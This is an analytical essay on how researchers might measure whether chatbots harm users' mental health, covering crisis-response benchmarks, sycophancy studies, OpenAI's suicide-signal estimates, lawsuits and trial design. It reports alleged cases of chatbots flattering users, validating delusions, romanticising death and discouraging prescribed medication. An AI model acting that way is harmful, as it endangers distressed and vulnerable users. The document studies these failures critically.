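The clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. GPT-4o, used as an automated judge, agreed with the clinicians' majority rating at 0.81. A majority of three is a steadier standard than one person's rating, so the higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4o was better than a clinician. When the researchers counted GPT-4o as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76, so GPT-4o was about as consistent as another clinician would have been.

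In 63 of the 229 cases in which two clinicians differed, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". The scoring rules make such extreme disagreements likely, since a single serious fault is enough for the worst rating on a dimension. The four automated judges each missed between 16 and 24 of the 106 ratings that a majority of clinicians placed in the most dangerous category.

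VERA-MH measures something quite different from sycophancy. The most common serious fault, recorded in 144 of the 270 ratings on the relevant dimension, was that the chatbot never clearly asked whether the user was suicidal or safe. Only one of the 270 supportiveness ratings fell in the worst category because of excessive validation. A developer could therefore make a chatbot much less sycophantic without improving its VERA-MH results.

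The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, as did some of the researchers, and had trained together on the scoring rules, so other clinicians might agree with each other less. They rated the realism of the simulated users' writing at 2.9 out of 5 on average. The simulated users were as open about suicide as instructed in only 36.5% of ratings, which matters because hints are harder to recognise than plain statements. None of the profiles described anyone under 18. The researchers acknowledge they don't yet know whether the results carry over to real conversations or to what happens to users.

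### When a crisis banner appears

A company can also add safeguards outside the model, such as a banner with a link to a crisis line. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the banner in ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's feature for health advice. They began two days after its launch. They described seven patients with suicidal thoughts, once with medical findings such as blood test results and once without. They made 16 variants of each version by changing details such as the patient's race and sex, and collected 224 responses.

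The banner appeared for only four of the 14 versions, and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten. One patient was a 27-year-old who had thought of a particular way to kill himself. Without test results, the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which don't indicate his risk of suicide, it appeared in none.

In both versions, however, ChatGPT Health advised this patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the study's physicians had judged acceptable. The advice would have received a perfect score both times, while the banner's score would have dropped from perfect to zero. Tests run through the API might miss the banner because it is part of the product, not the model.

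Ramaswamy and colleagues also report that the banner was less reliable for patients who had thought of a method. It appeared for one of the six versions describing such patients and, by subtraction, for three of the other eight. There were only seven patients, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The effect of the blood tests is much clearer, although it comes from one patient and a fixed prompt that asked ChatGPT Health to choose a level of urgency.

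Alerts to parents may have similar problems. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) describes how the non-profit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers with more than a dozen accounts. Parents often received alerts about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders late or not at all. OpenAI objected that parental controls can take hours to become active, and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media replied that it had linked some accounts for long enough and that none produced a timely alert. The test measured whether alerts arrived, so researchers would still have to find out whether parents act on them and whether that prevents suicide attempts.

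### Sycophancy and suggestions to seek help

Some kinds of sycophancy may matter more in a crisis than others. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 users whose distress grew over 16 turns and ended in thoughts of suicide, self-harm or harming someone else. They based the users on features of 40 publicly reported cases and ran each user's conversations with and without a delusion. An automated judge recorded whether each reply encouraged the user to seek professional or other human support.

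Two of the six models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, suggested help in at least 97% of their replies during the final phase, with or without a delusion. The smaller open models did much worse when there was a delusion. OLMo-3-7B suggested help at least once in this phase in 66% of conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% of those with one. When Aquilina and colleagues prompted the models to assess the distress before replying, the models recognised it in 88–99% of the late messages with a delusion and 94–100% of those without, so a failure to notice distress doesn't explain the difference. A model's score for detecting a crisis can thus be a poor predictor of whether it will suggest help.

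GPT-5.4 labelled 50 matched pairs of conversations for three of the four kinds of sycophancy that ELEPHANT measures. The researchers then counted how many turns in a row had shown each kind, and correlated this count with whether the model suggested help in the final phase.

| Kind of sycophancy | Correlation with suggesting help, no delusion | Correlation with suggesting help, delusion |
|---|---|---|
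| Accepting the user's framing | +0.26 | −0.44 |
| Validating the user's feelings | about −0.33 | about −0.33 |
| Hedging instead of giving clear guidance | +0.18 | +0.42 |

When a distressed person says they are exhausted and hopeless, a chatbot that agrees may just be accepting the truth, which isn't sycophancy as defined here. Accepting someone's claim that God has ordered them to die is sycophantic, and may leave the chatbot with no reason to suggest a doctor. This would explain why the first correlation changes sign.

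A single sycophancy score would hide most of this. Suppose a developer added the three kinds with equal weight, and they were uncorrelated. Without a delusion, the total's correlation with suggesting help would be (0.26 − 0.33 + 0.18) / √3, or about 0.06. With a delusion, it would be about −0.20, less than half as strong as for framing alone.

Both variables in these correlations are ratings of the chatbots' text. One language model labelled the sycophancy and another judged whether the reply suggested help, so the −0.44 is not a correlation between sycophancy and suicide. The users were also fictional, unlike the people in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed. Aquilina and colleagues say that they measured replies, not clinical outcomes.

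They suggest that each delusional claim a model leaves unchallenged makes it harder for the model to intervene later. The correlations are weak evidence for that, because they combine six very different models. GPT-5.5 and Claude rarely confirmed delusions and nearly always suggested help, while some of the smaller models did the reverse. Those differences alone could produce a strong negative correlation, even if leaving claims unchallenged had no effect later in a conversation. Researchers could check this by calculating the correlation separately for each model.

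### What OpenAI's estimates count

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It warned that both figures might change materially as its methods improved. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies the 0.15% to 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week, which assumes that the share hasn't changed as ChatGPT has grown.

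OpenAI has since reported several times that ChatGPT replies better to such users. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes that help the model connect warning signs within a long conversation or across separate ones. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* gives a more recent test result.

| Reported | What OpenAI measured | Result |
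|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Replies in live use that didn't fully follow its guidelines | Estimated 65% fewer |
| October 2025 | Clinicians' ratings on difficult conversations | 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
| October 2025 | Automated ratings on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | 91% followed the guidelines, up from 77% |
| May 2026 | Safe replies in long test conversations | Improved by 50% |
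| May 2026 | Safe replies when warning signs came from earlier conversations | Improved by 39% |
| October 2026 | Replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm | About 99% followed the guidelines, compared with 86% for an earlier model |

The first and third results are quite consistent. A rise from 77% to 91% means the share of failing replies fell by 61%, from 23% to 9%. The May results are harder to interpret because OpenAI gave no starting point. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The clinicians' result also depends on who rated the replies, given how often OpenAI's clinicians disagreed.

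These figures all describe replies, while the 0.15% describes users. It reflects what people wrote, whatever they did next, so it isn't an incidence of suicide, which is the number of suicide deaths in a population over a period, usually per 100,000 people a year. It also includes the same person again each week the signs recur. At 1.35 million users a week, the weekly counts would add up to about 70 million in a year. That total could come from 70 million people who each showed signs in one week, or from 2.7 million who each showed them in 26 weeks.

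Detection errors matter a lot when the signs are so rare. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 users write about planning suicide, and that the detector finds eight of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, that adds about seven people, so it flags 15 in 10,000, or 0.15%. Almost half of those flagged would be false alarms. Detectors can also miss serious content. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, some content that ChatGPT should have blocked got through because a classifier underestimated how serious it was.

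A safer chatbot could raise the share of users who show explicit signs of suicide risk without anyone becoming more suicidal. VERA-MH gives chatbots higher scores for asking directly about suicidal thoughts, and a user who has only hinted at a plan may describe it when asked. A fall in the share wouldn't prove that fewer people were in danger either, because users might have stopped confiding in the chatbot.

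### What a lawsuit can establish

Lawsuits over deaths start from the outcome and work back to the conversation. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* describes a lawsuit that Kristie Carrier filed in June 2026 over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, Alice. The complaint alleges that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times over 18 months, and that ChatGPT affirmed her feelings instead of directing her to crisis support. It also says she had been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder.

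If such a case goes to trial, the court can examine the full chat logs, the model version and the company's records of what its safety systems detected. It can also hear evidence about the rest of the person's life before deciding whether the chatbot probably contributed to the death. No benchmark provides this much information about one person. But a complaint is one side's account, and OpenAI disputes such claims. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that in the case of Adam Raine, who died at 16, the company argued that his own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm.

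A person's history can make the cause of a crisis more or less clear, but rarely settles it. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the parents of Mathias, who died in April 2026, say he had no history of mental illness and that police identified long philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor. If their account is accurate, an earlier illness is a less likely explanation than it might be for Alice Carrier. Something unknown to his family and the police could still have played a part.

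Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026, a federal judge let a lawsuit over his suicide continue alongside one over her death. The judge reasoned that whether the chatbot caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

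Some of the alleged replies would get very low safety ratings. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* describes a complaint over the death of Austin Gordon, which accuses ChatGPT of romanticising death and reassuring him that he shouldn't be afraid of it. If the logs contain such replies, the case would connect them with a death, but it wouldn't show how many people received similar replies and lived, or how many died after good ones.

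Lawsuits can't be used to estimate a rate because they depend on who discovers the logs and decides to sue. Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, had confided in ChatGPT but not in her parents or her closest friend, and her therapist didn't know she was suicidal. Her family learned of the nearly 1,800 pages of conversations only when the friend asked to see her laptop months later. According to NPR, her parents chose not to sue, so a count of lawsuits would leave her out.

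Counts also differ in what they include. Digital Trends mentioned at least seven suicides linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 and at least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o, while IBTimes UK counted at least 18 related lawsuits in California by June 2026. Nobody knows how many deaths went unreported, so dividing seven deaths by 900 million users, which gives less than one per 100 million, is almost no help in estimating the risk.

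Nobody knows how many of the reported deaths would have happened anyway. If 1 in 10,000 users died by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, that would be 90,000 deaths among 900 million users. If only 1% of these people had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, 900 families a year could find distressing logs even if the chatbot had never caused a death. But if it caused 500 further deaths a year and 2% of those families sued, there would be only ten lawsuits. Lawsuit counts also leave out people who decided against an attempt after talking to a chatbot. Researchers would have to count them too before they could say whether a chatbot raises or lowers the number of suicides.

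## When a short-term effect can stand in for severe harm

The fourth premise is that the early changes found in trials, such as less willingness to apologise or less satisfaction with one's social life, lead to ruinous decisions, psychosis or suicide. No published trial appears to have followed enough chatbot users for long enough to test this.

Medical researchers have long used surrogate outcomes, which are early, common measures that stand in for late or rare ones. For example, they may judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. For chatbots, a surrogate might be how firmly users hold a delusion. Researchers would hope that a chatbot that weakens delusions also keeps people out of hospital.

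### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict standard. A measure is a surrogate only if testing whether the treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. To apply this to a chatbot trial, let x be the chatbot that researchers assign to a person, S(t) the person's surrogate measurements up to time t, and λ(t) the rate at which people who have not yet come to harm do so at time t. Prentice's two criteria are then:

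1. **The surrogate captures the whole effect:** λ(t | S(t), x) = λ(t | S(t)). Among people with the same surrogate measurements, it makes no difference to the risk which chatbot they used.
2. **The surrogate predicts the outcome:** λ(t | S(t)) ≠ λ(t). Knowing someone's measurements changes the estimate of their risk.

He also requires that the treatment's effect on the surrogate change the average risk, so that E[λ(t | S(t)) | x] ≠ E[λ(t | S(t))]. This excludes cases in which some people's measurements improve, others' worsen, and the resulting changes in risk exactly cancel out.

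Suppose researchers assign people with delusions to either a flattering chatbot or a franker one. Two men, one from each group, have both gone from 80% to 60% sure of their delusions. If conviction captures the chatbots' whole effect on the risk of ending up in hospital, the two men now have the same risk. That would be false if one of them had also stopped sleeping because of his chatbot.

Whether a short-term measure can stand in for severe harm depends on the treatments it is used to compare. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which may work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure but is unlikely to work for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, users' conviction might work for comparing a sycophantic model with a franker one, but be useless for testing a crisis banner.

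Few measures could meet this standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* considers the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Statisticians have since developed other ways to validate a surrogate, but these still require some data on the true outcome, and researchers have almost none for chatbots.

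### The heart drugs that stopped the wrong thing

Fleming and DeMets report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that people who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack have an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. Drugs that suppressed the irregular heartbeats therefore seemed likely to save lives, and more than 200,000 people a year in the United States were taking them before anyone had tested whether they reduced deaths.

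The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested it. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers gave 2,309 patients one of three drugs, and the irregular beats subsided in 1,727 of them. They then randomly assigned these 1,727 to continue the drug or switch to a placebo. The randomised comparison therefore included only patients whose surrogate had improved, which should have favoured the drugs.

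After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, the problem the drugs had suppressed.

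Irregular heartbeats predicted death, but they didn't capture the drugs' whole effect. Fleming and DeMets can only speculate about why. They think the most plausible explanation when a surrogate fails is usually that the treatment has some other effect that nobody intended or noticed.

### Why correlation is not enough

The problem with the heart drugs also appeared in AIDS trials. Fleming and DeMets reviewed 16 trials that used the CD4 cell count, a measure of the immune system, as a surrogate. The count improved significantly in seven of the eight trials in which treatment delayed AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight in which it didn't. So treatment delayed AIDS or death in seven of the 13 trials where the count improved (54%), barely more than the 50% across all 16.

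Surrogates can also miss a benefit. In a trial of children with a rare immune disorder, interferon-gamma reduced serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the two laboratory measures that researchers had planned to rely on. Similarly, a better crisis banner might prevent suicides without making anyone less deluded or dependent.

Even a surrogate that causes the outcome can mislead. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate helps people on average, yet the treatment harms them on average. In an invented example, 10,000 people with delusions switch to a more candid chatbot. For 9,000 of them, conviction in their delusions falls by 10 points out of 100, and each point lowers the chance of a crisis by 1 in 100,000, which prevents 0.9 crises.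 The other 1,000 feel attacked, and their conviction rises by 10 points. They are more fragile, so each point raises their chance of a crisis by 1 in 5,000, which causes two crises. Average conviction falls by eight points, and lower conviction is safer for everyone, but the switch causes about one more crisis than it prevents.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. In this example, lower conviction must never go with worse outcomes, the franker chatbot must shift the whole distribution of conviction downwards, and people with equal conviction must do at least as well on the franker chatbot as on the other. Researchers can check the second condition in a short trial, but they can't check the third without data on the severe outcome.

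### Conviction in a false belief

Clinicians can measure conviction by asking patients how sure they are of a belief, from 0 to 100%. If a chatbot agrees with the man who thinks his colleagues are threatening him through the office calendar, he could become certain of it, then confront a colleague or quit his job. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) calls for research into when chatbots amplify beliefs in this way, particularly over long periods of use.

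It is hard to predict from people's beliefs whether they will act on them. *Acting on delusions. II* (Buchanan, Reed and colleagues, 1993) studied 79 psychiatric inpatients with delusions. When other people described the patients' behaviour, acting on a delusion was not associated with any of the delusion's measured features. When patients described their own behaviour, those who had acted were more likely to have looked for evidence and to feel sad, frightened or anxious because of the belief. They also tended to become less sure of the belief when someone challenged it, so the people who act aren't simply the ones whose beliefs are hardest to change.

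A chatbot could also do harm without changing how strongly the man believes something. It could keep him talking until dawn, or help him plan a confrontation over a belief he was already certain of. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 reports of harm and found that the chatbot had validated a delusion in almost half of the cases. In the others, the harm may have come about differently, or the reports may have left the validation out.

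Reducing conviction in a delusion might even be dangerous for some people. A man who stops believing in a plot against him may have to accept that he is ill and that he lost his job for nothing. *Modeling the Longitudinal Effects of Insight on Depression, Quality of Life* (Ehrminger, Urbach and colleagues, 2019) found that patients with schizophrenia and related disorders who were more aware of their illness at the start became more depressed and more suicidal over the next year. But half of the 738 patients did not return for the second assessment, and being aware of an illness is not the same as doubting a particular belief.

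More recent evidence is reassuring. Lopez-Morinigo, Diaz-Caneja and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in insight and outcome over the early course of first-episode psychosis*, followed 443 patients through four weeks of drug treatment. Those who became more aware of their illness were more likely to recover and were no more depressed or suicidal than the rest. But these patients had doctors and medication, and someone who stops believing a delusion while talking to a chatbot may have neither. This is a reason to track users' mood as well as how strongly they believe the delusion, but not a reason to leave delusions unchallenged.

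Reducing conviction does not require a cold manner either. Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, randomly assigned 130 patients with persecutory delusions to a new therapy or to "befriending", in which the same psychologists were warm, avoided confrontation and mostly talked about everyday topics. After six months, conviction was 10.7 points lower with the therapy than with befriending (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 19.8). But conviction also fell in the befriending group, from an average of 86 to 60, according to a later analysis, *Learning How to Improve the Treatment of Persecutory Delusions*. The trial had no untreated group, so it is unclear how much of that fall befriending caused. The result still suggests that a warmth rating would be of little use for predicting a chatbot's effect on conviction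 unless researchers also knew whether the chatbot steered people away from the delusion or helped them to develop it.

### Emotional dependence scores

Dependence on a chatbot could lead to a crisis by isolating the user. If the widower who writes to a chatbot every night instead of answering his daughter's calls becomes suicidal, nobody who could help him will notice. In the 185 reports, isolation was common and companionship was the most frequent reason for using a chatbot, which fits this account, but the reports include no unharmed users for comparison.

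Studies of other technology suggest that dependence scores might predict severe harm. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (2025) followed 4,285 American children from about the age of ten. Those whose social media use became increasingly addictive were 2.14 times as likely to show suicidal behaviour as those with low addictive use. However, distress may cause children to lose control of their use, and addictive use is closer to problematic use than to emotional attachment. The association is also weaker than the nearly fourfold one between irregular heartbeats and cardiac death, which did not predict the effect of the drugs.

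Dependence scores would miss any harm that doesn't require attachment. For example, a first-time user could ask a chatbot about a method of suicide and get an answer before forming any attachment to it.

These scores could also improve for the wrong reason. Suppose a company makes its chatbot colder and the widower stops writing to it. His dependence score falls, but he still doesn't call his daughter, and he has lost the only place where he might have mentioned that he wanted to die. If the company surveys only current users, he also drops out of the average, which makes the colder chatbot look even better. Researchers would have to keep following people who stop using the chatbot.

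### Hours of use

Hours of use are the easiest of the three to measure, because companies already have the data. The most obvious way long hours could harm users is by costing them sleep. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* also suggests that chatbots' safeguards may weaken during very long conversations.

The evidence on total screen time is mixed. In the American study, addictive use was associated with suicidal behaviour, but total screen time at the start was not. But *Associations of screen time and physical activity with suicidality in adolescents*, which followed 28,613 Danish children, found that those who spent at least six hours a day in front of screens at age 11 were more likely to have attempted suicide by 18 than those who spent less than two hours. The relative risk was about 2.0 for girls and 3.6 for boys. The Danish study compared extremes, which may explain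 some of the difference between the two studies' results. Neither study assigned children to more or less screen time, so neither shows what effect limiting it would have.

Hours of use are the weakest candidate to stand in for severe harm. Many of the ways a chatbot could harm someone take very little time, such as spending five minutes helping a person write a disastrous resignation letter. A daily limit could cut off a woman who is halfway through describing a suicide plan, or send her to another chatbot with weaker safeguards. A safer chatbot might even increase the hours, for instance by keeping her talking until her sister arrives. Conviction is the strongest candidate, but only for comparing how chatbots respond to delusions.

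### The case for not waiting

Despite these failures, insisting on severe outcomes has drawbacks. Researchers who rely on deaths to learn that a chatbot is dangerous have to wait for people to die, and an earlier measure might have saved some of them by prompting the company to act. Developers also update their chatbots so often that a model may be replaced before a study of it ends. Prentice points out that a surrogate can make a trial smaller or shorter, and that some trials are feasible only with one. Fleming and DeMets describe a cancer prevention trial that could have required more than 50,000 men if it had counted symptomatic disease or deaths. Using biopsies instead cut the number to about a third.

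Surrogates also sometimes work. Fleming and DeMets accept that blood pressure appears reliable for judging low-dose diuretics, and they cite a trial in which the drug simvastatin lowered both cholesterol and deaths. A chatbot's early effects can matter in themselves, because someone who is less terrified of his colleagues is better off even if he was never going to end up in hospital.

Fleming and DeMets recommend using surrogates to decide which treatments to test in a large trial, and true outcomes to decide whether those treatments work. A developer with ten versions of a model could similarly drop the ones that make simulated or consenting users more confident in false beliefs, without claiming that the remaining versions are safe. The developer could still mistakenly discard a version that would have helped people, as nearly happened with the drug in the interferon trial, but that mistake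 wouldn't expose millions of people to an untested model.

Using a surrogate to approve a release, even provisionally, would take more evidence. Researchers would need randomised trials showing that better-rated chatbots improve the surrogate. They would then have to show that changes in the surrogate predict independently recorded severe harm, such as a hospital admission, after accounting for how ill people were at the start. They would also need several comparisons between chatbots in which larger effects on the surrogate went with larger effects on harm, since the two could match by chance in a single comparison. Throughout, they would have to record lost sleep, missed medication and users who leave, because a chatbot could do harm through any of these while the surrogate improves. So far, only the trials of sycophantic chatbots provide part of this evidence, and only for mild effects.

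Approval would also need an end date. American regulators conditionally approved flosequinan, a drug for heart failure, because it helped patients exercise. They required the manufacturer to complete a trial that counted deaths. The trial found a 43% higher risk of death, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. A regulator could let a company release a chatbot on similar terms, with a deadline for outcome data and an agreement to withdraw the model if the data show harm. Its users would bear the risk in the meantime, as the patients who took flosequinan did.

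## Study designs that could test the link, and how many people each needs

A deadline for outcome data would do little good if the company met it with a study that wrongly attributed users' illnesses to the chatbot, or that found no harm only because too few people took part. Several study designs can avoid at least one of these mistakes, and the number of people they need ranges from a few hundred to millions.

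### How mania can make a harmless chatbot look dangerous

If heavy chatbot users are admitted to psychiatric hospitals more often than light users, mania could explain the difference even if chatbots do no harm. People in a manic episode may write to a chatbot all night, and they are far more likely to need hospital care. In *Behavioral and Self-reported Data Collected From Smartphones*, Dominiak, Kaczmarek-Majer and colleagues (2022) used an app to track 51 people with bipolar disorder. Participants sent more and longer text messages in manic or mixed states than when they were well, and the messages increased as the mania became more severe. Those messages went to other people, but the same urge to write could easily extend to chatbots.

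A hypothetical example illustrates how large the distortion can be. Of 10,000 people with bipolar disorder, 1,000 are manic. Sixty per cent of the manic people use a chatbot heavily, compared with 20% of the others. Hospitals admit 10% of the manic people and 0.5% of the others, regardless of their chatbot use.

| | People | Of whom manic | Admissions | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 2,400 | 600 | 69 | 2.9% |
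| Light users | 7,600 | 400 | 76 | 1.0% |

Heavy users are almost three times as likely to enter hospital, although the chatbot has no effect on anyone. The difference comes from confounding, because mania affects both chatbot use and admission. It would disappear if researchers compared manic people only with other manic people.

Researchers seldom know when a manic episode began. Adjusting for mania could also hide real harm. If a chatbot kept someone awake until they became manic, comparing that person only with equally manic people would remove the effect the researchers were looking for.

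If the outcome is mania rather than admission, the same example shows reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had diagnosed him with psychosis and started treatment. The chatbot use may have affected his recovery, but it can't have caused the original illness.

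Cause and effect can also run in both directions. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man who had taken several drugs, slept about five hours in six nights and talked intensely to GPT-4o before doctors detained him in hospital. The drugs were probably the main cause of his episode, but the chatbot discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused it. His illness may have driven him to the chatbot, which may then have delayed his treatment.

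Illness can also distort sycophancy scores. If manic people elicit worse replies from chatbots, as simulated manic users did in SIM-VAIL, a conversation's score could predict hospital admission even if the replies did not contribute to it.

### Randomised rollout

A company could remove this problem by randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot. Each group, or arm, would then have about the same share of people with mania, loneliness or anything else that affects their risk. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 already assigned users this way, but it measured what they liked instead of what happened to them.

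The number of users needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the yearly risk of harm with the safer version and p₁ is the risk with the other. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that if the versions were equally safe, the study would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the statistical power at 80%, so a real difference of the expected size has an 80% chance of reaching significance.

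Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users of the safer version come to serious harm each year, and that the relative risk (p₁ divided by p₀) is 1.5. Then p₀ = 0.0001 and p₁ = 0.00015, and the formula gives about 784,000 users per arm. About 196 people would come to serious harm, 78 in the safer version's arm and 118 in the other. The study's precision depends much more on the number of people harmed than on the 1.57 million who are not.

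The table gives the number of users per arm for other risks.

| Yearly risk with the safer version | Relative risk 2 | Relative risk 1.5 | Relative risk 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,300 | 7,700 | 163,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 78,300 | 1.64 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 784,000 | 16.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.35 million | 7.84 million | 165 million |

The top row might suit a study of moderate emotional dependence, and the bottom two might suit studies of suicidal crises. The right-hand column may be the most realistic for commercial chatbots, because they differ from one another much less than the extreme versions used in experiments. A university could not recruit two arms of 16.5 million people each, but together they would make up less than 4% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

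These figures assume that every user in one arm has a different experience from users in the other. If only 10% of users ever have a conversation in which the two versions behave differently, and the relative risk is 1.5 for them and 1 for everyone else, the relative risk across the whole arm is only 1.05, and the study would need about 64 million users per arm. The company could greatly reduce that number by choosing, before the study starts, a type of message that marks the relevant conversations, such as a user's first mention of a suspicious belief, and counting outcomes only after that message. The comparison would still be fair because both versions behave alike until then, and 7.8 million users per arm would include the 784,000 whose experience differed.

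A company that replaces its model every three months can't follow a version for a year. Users would face only about a quarter of the yearly risk in that time, so a trial would need about 3.1 million users per arm, and it would miss harm that takes longer to develop. If hospital records capture only half the crises in each arm, the trial would need twice as many users.

The main ethical objection is that the study might harm people. With a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and a relative risk of 1.5, the study would harm about 39 people who would have been safe with the other version. However, releasing the worse version to 900 million users without a study would harm about 45,000 more people a year. Randomisation is therefore easiest to defend when the company would otherwise release the new version to everyone and doesn't know which version is safer. Making a chatbot more sycophantic just to see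 who becomes ill would be indefensible. Users should know that the company is studying their health, and independent monitors should be able to stop the study early, as the researchers in the heart drug trial did.

A single comparison also can't show that sycophancy scores predict harm, because one version might cause more harm for a reason unrelated to its score. Researchers would need several comparisons, as with surrogates.

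### What regulators learned from antidepressant trials

Drug regulators faced a similar problem with antidepressants and suicide, and partly solved it by pooling small trials. In 2004, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents taking these drugs. It based the warning on 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients. None of the patients died by suicide, but about 4% of those who took an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those who took a placebo.

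The formula above gives about 1,140 people per arm to detect a rise from 2% to 4%. The trials averaged about 180 people each, counting all arms, so most had little chance of detecting the difference alone. Pooling them also required a consistent definition of the outcome, because doctors in different trials had described similar events in different words. Specialists organised by Columbia University reclassified the reports without knowing which patients had taken the drug.

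The FDA later pooled 295 trials with more than 77,000 adults. Some patients died by suicide, but too few to show whether the drugs affected the number of suicides. The effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour depended on age. Compared with placebo, the drugs were associated with about five more cases per 1,000 patients aged 18 to 24, and six fewer per 1,000 patients aged 65 or over.

Developers could copy this approach by recording the same few outcomes in every A/B test and letting outside researchers pool the results. Chatbots might also harm some groups and help others, which an overall average would hide. But pooling may not provide enough people to study deaths. Even the 77,000 people in the antidepressant trials were too few, so the FDA relied on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, which are only a surrogate for suicide.

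### Case-control studies

When an outcome is rare, it is more efficient to start with the people who came to harm. A case-control study compares how common an exposure was among these people, the cases, and among similar people who did not come to harm, the controls. Here the exposure could be using a chatbot version whose sycophancy score is above a certain level.

The formula for a randomised rollout also works here, with p₀ as the share of controls who were exposed and p₁ as the share of cases who were. If half the controls were exposed and the true odds ratio is 1.5, then p₁ is 60%, and researchers need about 385 cases and as many controls. That total of 770 people compares with almost 1.6 million in the randomised study, because researchers collect data on only a few hundred unharmed people instead of everyone. The design needs more people if nearly all users have a sycophantic chatbot.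 With 90% of controls exposed, it takes about 1,260 cases and as many controls.

A case-control study of whether chatbot use leads to psychosis must select its cases without regard to chatbot use. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the Vanderbilt study, found its 28 cases through a keyword search for AI. That method suits a study of what such cases look like, but the 28 cases couldn't be used in a case-control study because all of them had used a chatbot by definition. A better study would take everyone who entered a hospital with a first psychotic episode and then find out which chatbots, if any, they had used.

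Recruiting volunteers can cause a similar selection problem, because people who believe a chatbot harmed them are more likely to come forward than people who became ill but don't suspect their chatbot. According to *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study* (Singh, 2026), OpenAI raised this objection to the Stanford study of 19 users' chat logs. The controls also have to come from the same population as the cases. If the cases are hospital patients in Nashville and the controls are members of an online forum about AI, the controls will probably use chatbots more, which could make chatbots appear to prevent psychosis.

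Recall bias can also distort the results. A mother whose son has attempted suicide may go over every message he showed her, while the mother of a healthy control has no reason to remember any. The first mother would report more disturbing replies even if both sons had received the same ones. Chat logs avoid this bias if researchers hide who came to harm from the person or automated judge scoring them.

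Even with logs, a user's illness can affect the chatbot's replies, so it may be better to assign each person the benchmark score of the version they used than to score their own conversations. A user becoming manic can't change the benchmark score, which is also the score whose ability to predict harm is in question. Confounding could still arise if people who are becoming ill choose more sycophantic versions.

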